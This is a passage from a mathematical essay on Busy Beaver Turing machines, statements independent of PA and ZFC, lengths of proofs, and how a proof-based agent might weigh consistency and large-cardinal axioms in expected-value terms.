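| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira |
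| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

O'Rear's and Wade's machines save states by leaving out the axioms of choice and foundation. In letters about these records, Ligocki and House explain why the machines still test ZFC. One can translate any proof of a contradiction from ZFC into one from the remaining axioms by restricting its quantifiers to suitable smaller universes, such as Gödel's L. Each machine therefore halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

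The letters also contain a warning that machines of this kind are so technical that small bugs could remain, and that nobody seemed to have formally verified any of them, down to the one with 432 states. The 254-state and 215-state machines come with proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Their builders used ChatGPT to help design the 254-state machine and Claude to help formalise both.

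In February 2026 Matthew House built two machines for other theories. One replaces ZF with a small set theory that can interpret PA. The other adds choice and a statement that Friedman showed is equivalent, over ZFC, to the existence of arbitrarily large subtle cardinals. Subtle cardinals are much larger than Mahlo cardinals but smaller than measurable ones. These two machines and the record machine are concrete programs on which the candidate base theories differ. The table assumes that all its theories are consistent.

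| States | Cannot prove that the machine runs forever | Can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 372 | PA | ZFC |
| 215 | PA, ZFC | ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal |
| 493 | PA, ZFC, ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals | ZFC with a measurable cardinal |

For both PA and ZFC, the 215-state machine is the smallest known machine whose halting the theory can't settle. PA can't prove that this machine runs forever because it can't prove that ZF is consistent. House's 372-state machine is still useful as an example of a machine whose halting ZFC can settle but PA can't.

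### All programs with up to five states

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. A program that could compute BB(n) for every n could decide whether any given n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute the whole function, but some individual values can be found.

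In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. An online collaboration proved it in Coq in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. Contributors completed a translation into Lean in July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026).

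There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 need separate treatment once one removes redundant cases. Simulation deals with those that halt. Many of the others soon fall into a loop, which a program can detect. For nearly all the remaining machines, a program looks for a set of configurations with three properties:

1. It contains the starting configuration.
2. A step of the machine never leads out of the set.
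3. The set contains no configuration in which the machine halts.

By induction, a machine with such a set never halts. The same method proves in PA that the delivery robot's depot never has more than 3 waiting parcels. Only 13 machines needed individual proofs, and one of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat.

Independence limits how far this programme can go. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(215) is some number b. ZFC could also prove, by calculation, that the 215-state machine does not halt within b steps. It could then prove that the machine never halts and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that PA can prove Con(ZFC) if one adds the true value of BB(215) as an axiom.

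### Between six states and 215

ZFC thus settles whether each machine with at most five states halts, but it fails for some machine with 215 states. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, the five-state proof uses only techniques that can be formalised in ZF. The smallest size at which ZFC fails could be anywhere from 6 to 215 states. From that size up, ZFC fails for some machines of each size but still settles many others, including every machine that halts.

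Aaronson at first conjectured that ZF can't prove the value of BB(20) and that PA can't prove the value of BB(10). In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he considers lowering the figure for ZFC to 7, 8 or 9, because six-state machines turned out to run much longer than anyone had shown before. When a reader asked why long runs should make independence more likely, he replied that he had no idea, but felt he should adjust downwards. These figures are guesses, and a better argument may still settle whether a machine halts when earlier attempts at a proof have failed.

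At the end of February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's count of unsettled six-state machines was 1,214. One of the hardest, Antihydra, depends on the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on, in which each number is one and a half times the last, rounded down. The machine halts if at some point more than two thirds of the numbers so far are odd. If odd and even numbers appeared at random, this would be extremely unlikely after a long start with many even numbers, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

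The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes a system based on Gemini that found short arithmetical rules for 11 other six-state machines and proved the rules in Lean. It is still unknown whether those machines halt. Nothing about them suggests that a large-cardinal axiom would help. Settling the question seems to require new ideas in number theory, which may be available in PA.

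Programs whose behaviour depends on ZFC's consistency may therefore never arise in ordinary software, but they arise immediately in the design of proof-based agents. A successor that acts on proofs in T searches the proofs of T, and the claim that it will never find a proof of 0 = 1 is Con(T).

### Bounded runs and the length of proofs

PA can prove every true claim about a bounded run of a program. For example, "The 215-state machine does not halt within 10^100 steps" is a Δ0 sentence, so if it is true, PA can prove it by calculation. But that proof would have to go through every step, so it would be too long for anyone to write down, and an agent with a deadline could not use it.

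Induction already shortens many proofs that a program halts. A member of the Busy Beaver collaboration found a six-state machine that halts only after running for more steps than a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one before. No computer could run it to the end, but a Coq proof of ordinary length shows that it halts by reasoning about many steps at once.

New axioms can shorten proofs further. Gödel announced a theorem of this kind in 1936, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a very general version. Let T be a consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms a program can recognise, and let φ be a sentence that T does not prove. Then no computable function f can guarantee that a theorem of T with a proof of m symbols in T + φ also has a proof of at most f(m) symbols in T. The argument is short:

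1. For any sentence χ, T + φ has a short proof of "φ or χ", because φ is an axiom. A program can calculate its length from χ.
2. Suppose there were a function f with the guarantee. A program could then find out whether T proves "φ or χ" by checking all proofs in T up to a length it could calculate.
3. T proves "φ or χ" if and only if T + ¬φ proves χ. So the program could decide which sentences T + ¬φ proves.
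4. T + ¬φ is consistent and contains Q, and no program can decide which sentences such a theory proves.

The theorem applies to every new axiom, true or false, so even a false axiom can enormously shorten proofs of true sentences. Sentences of the form "φ or χ" are artificial, though, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent would want the shorter proofs.

Pavel Pudlák's results from the 1980s concern a more useful family, the statements Con_T(n) that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Pudlák showed that when T is a theory such as PA or ZFC, it can prove Con_T(n) using at most a fixed power of n symbols. A proof that checked every string of n symbols would be much longer, because the number of strings grows exponentially. The shorter proof defines truth within T for sentences simple enough to occur in a proof of n symbols, then shows that such a proof can contain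 only true sentences.

Pudlák also proved, as Friedman had earlier, that no proof of Con_T(n) in T can be much shorter than n to some fixed positive power. The proof adapts Gödel's argument to proof lengths. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "T has no proof of G with at most n symbols". If T is consistent, every proof of G has more than n symbols. But T has a short proof that G follows from Con_T(m), where m is at most a fixed power of n. If T also had a very short proof of Con_T(m), combining the two would prove G in n symbols or fewer, which is a contradiction.

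Pudlák later raised the lower bound to n/(log n)², up to a constant factor. If n is 10^100, this is roughly 10^95 symbols. In T + Con(T), a proof of Con_T(n) needs little more than the symbols for writing n. So an agent still has a practical reason to add Con(T) even if it only wants to know that its successor will meet no contradiction in the next 10^100 symbols of proof.

Friedman gives an example from graph theory. A subcubic graph has at most three edge-ends at each node, where a loop counts as two. Consider a list of these graphs in which the first has at most 14 nodes, the second at most 15, and so on. If the list is long enough, one of the graphs fits inside a later one, with paths in the later graph standing for edges of the earlier one. SCG(13) is the length of the longest list in which this doesn't happen.

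The claim that SCG(13) exists is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA can prove it by calculation. In 2006 Friedman announced that SCG(13) is larger than the running time of any program that has a halting proof of at most 2↑↑2000 symbols (a tower of 2,000 twos) in Π¹₁-CA0, a part of second-order arithmetic much stronger than PA. A program that searches for SCG(13) runs for at least SCG(13) steps, so PA has no proof of feasible length that the search ends. In ZFC, the existence of SCG(k) for every k follows from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's graph minor theorem, whose published proof takes several hundred pages.

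### False and inconsistent axioms

An agent whose base theory is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that the 215-state machine halts. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, so the agent may refuse a good offer and wait forever, as in the earlier example with 1,000 and 2,000 coins. The theories in Herreshoff's endless sequence carry the same risk.

ZFC itself could have this kind of fault. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed out that if ZFC proved that Z halts, ZFC could still be consistent but wrong about Z. Checking more proofs for contradictions would never reveal such an error.

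An inconsistent theory is worse, because it proves that every action is safe. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an axiom that turned out to be inconsistent with ZFC. Measurable cardinals come from truth-preserving maps of the universe of sets into a part of it. Reinhardt proposed such a map j into the whole universe, other than the one that leaves everything unchanged. Kenneth Kunen published a refutation in 1971. It goes roughly as follows:

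1. Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves. Then κ is not j(α) for any ordinal α, because j leaves smaller ordinals alone and sends κ and everything above it past κ.
2. Let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Applying j to this sequence only removes its first term, so j(λ) = λ.
3. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and András Hajnal, there is a function F that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite set of ordinals below λ. Whenever A is a set of λ ordinals below λ, F takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A.
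4. Since j preserves truth, j(F) has the same property. Let A be the set of all j(α) with α below λ. Then A has a countably infinite subset s for which j(F) gives κ.
5. Because s is countable, s = j(t) for some countable set t. So κ = j(F(t)), which contradicts line 1.

The theorem in line 3 uses the axiom of choice, and nobody has found a contradiction between Reinhardt's axiom and ZF without choice. The example shows why combining axioms needs care. Choice adds no arithmetical theorems to ZF, but adding it to ZF with Reinhardt's axiom lets that theory prove every statement, even if it was consistent before.

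Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who had long doubted induction, announced in September 2011 that he could prove PA inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days. If he had been right, ZFC and all its large-cardinal extensions would have been inconsistent too, because they prove everything that PA proves. Choosing PA over ZFC therefore reduces only the additional risk that comes with stronger axioms.

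### Consistency statements and large cardinals as commitments

Adding Con(T) to T usually involves little additional risk. What happens depends on T:

- If T is inconsistent, it already proves everything, and the new axiom makes nothing worse.
- If T has no false Σ1 theorems, Con(T) is true and the new theory has no false Σ1 theorems either. Suppose T + Con(T) proves a Σ1 sentence σ. Then T proves "T is inconsistent, or σ". This is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and since T is consistent, σ is true.
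- If T is consistent but has false Σ1 theorems, the new theory may be inconsistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction.

A designer who already trusts T's proofs that programs halt therefore has good reason to add Con(T). Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists is a further commitment, because ZFC could be consistent, and even sound, while ZFC with that axiom was inconsistent. In that case ZFC would prove that no inaccessible cardinal exists.

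Adding the opposite axiom, that there are no inaccessible cardinals, carries no such risk. If inaccessible cardinals exist, let κ be the smallest. Then V_κ satisfies ZFC, contains no inaccessible cardinal, and has the same natural numbers as the full universe of sets. So ZFC with the opposite axiom proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as ZFC. An agent that wrongly rejects inaccessible cardinals therefore adds no false theorems about programs, though it misses some theorems it could have proved by accepting them.

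A designer can also take an intermediate position and add to PA only the claim that a stronger theory is consistent. Let I be the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal. PA + Con(ZFC + I) proves every Π1 theorem of ZFC + I, since consistency rules out false Π1 theorems. The statement that a program never deletes a file is Π1, so an agent with that goal can prove it in PA + Con(ZFC + I) whenever ZFC + I proves it, without asserting that I is true. If ZFC + I is inconsistent, PA + Con(ZFC + I) is inconsistent too. But if ZFC + I is consistent and has false Σ1 theorems, PA + Con(ZFC + I) does not prove them.

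### An example with probabilities

Suppose an agent can install an update that must never delete a certain file, and someone has proved in ZFC + I that the update is safe. For illustration, let a safe update have a value of 100, losing the file −10,000, and not installing 0. The agent is 99.9% confident that ZFC + I is consistent. If it is inconsistent, the proof gives no evidence of safety, and the agent considers the update equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

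The probability of losing the file is then 0.1% × 50%, or 0.05%. The expected value of installing the update is

0.9995 × 100 − 0.0005 × 10,000 = 94.95.

The agent can instead spend 20 units on a proof in ZFC, which it considers 99.99% likely to be consistent. This reduces the risk to 0.005%. The table also includes a case where losing the file costs 1,000,000 units.

| Choice | Expected value if the loss is 10,000 | Expected value if the loss is 1,000,000 |
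|---|---|---|
| Do not install | 0 | 0 |
| Install on the proof in ZFC + I | 94.95 | −400.05 |
| Buy a proof in ZFC, then install | 79.50 | 30.00 |

The ZFC proof becomes the better choice when the possible loss exceeds about 44,000 units. Sometimes ZFC cannot prove that the update is safe, as when the update deletes the file only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC. The agent must then either rely on the stronger theory or skip the update. With these credences, it should install the update if the possible loss is below 199,900 units.

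The 99.9% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Reinhardt's axiom is a reason not to be certain of new axioms, but one refuted proposal is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and inaccessible cardinals are a much weaker assumption. With a loss of 10,000, however, the agent does not need a precise figure, because installing the update is better than doing nothing unless the probability that ZFC + I is inconsistent exceeds about 2%.

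If the proof shows that a job will eventually finish, rather than that a file is safe, the agent must also consider the possibility that ZFC + I is consistent but proves false Σ1 sentences. If it assigns this another 0.1% probability, with the same even odds of failure and the same payoffs, the expected value of relying on the proof falls from 94.95 to 89.90.

Doubts about the proof checker could matter more than either of these. With the same even odds and a loss of 10,000 units, a 1% chance that the checker accepted an invalid proof would add about 50 units to the agent's expected loss, compared with about 5 from its doubt about the inaccessible cardinal.
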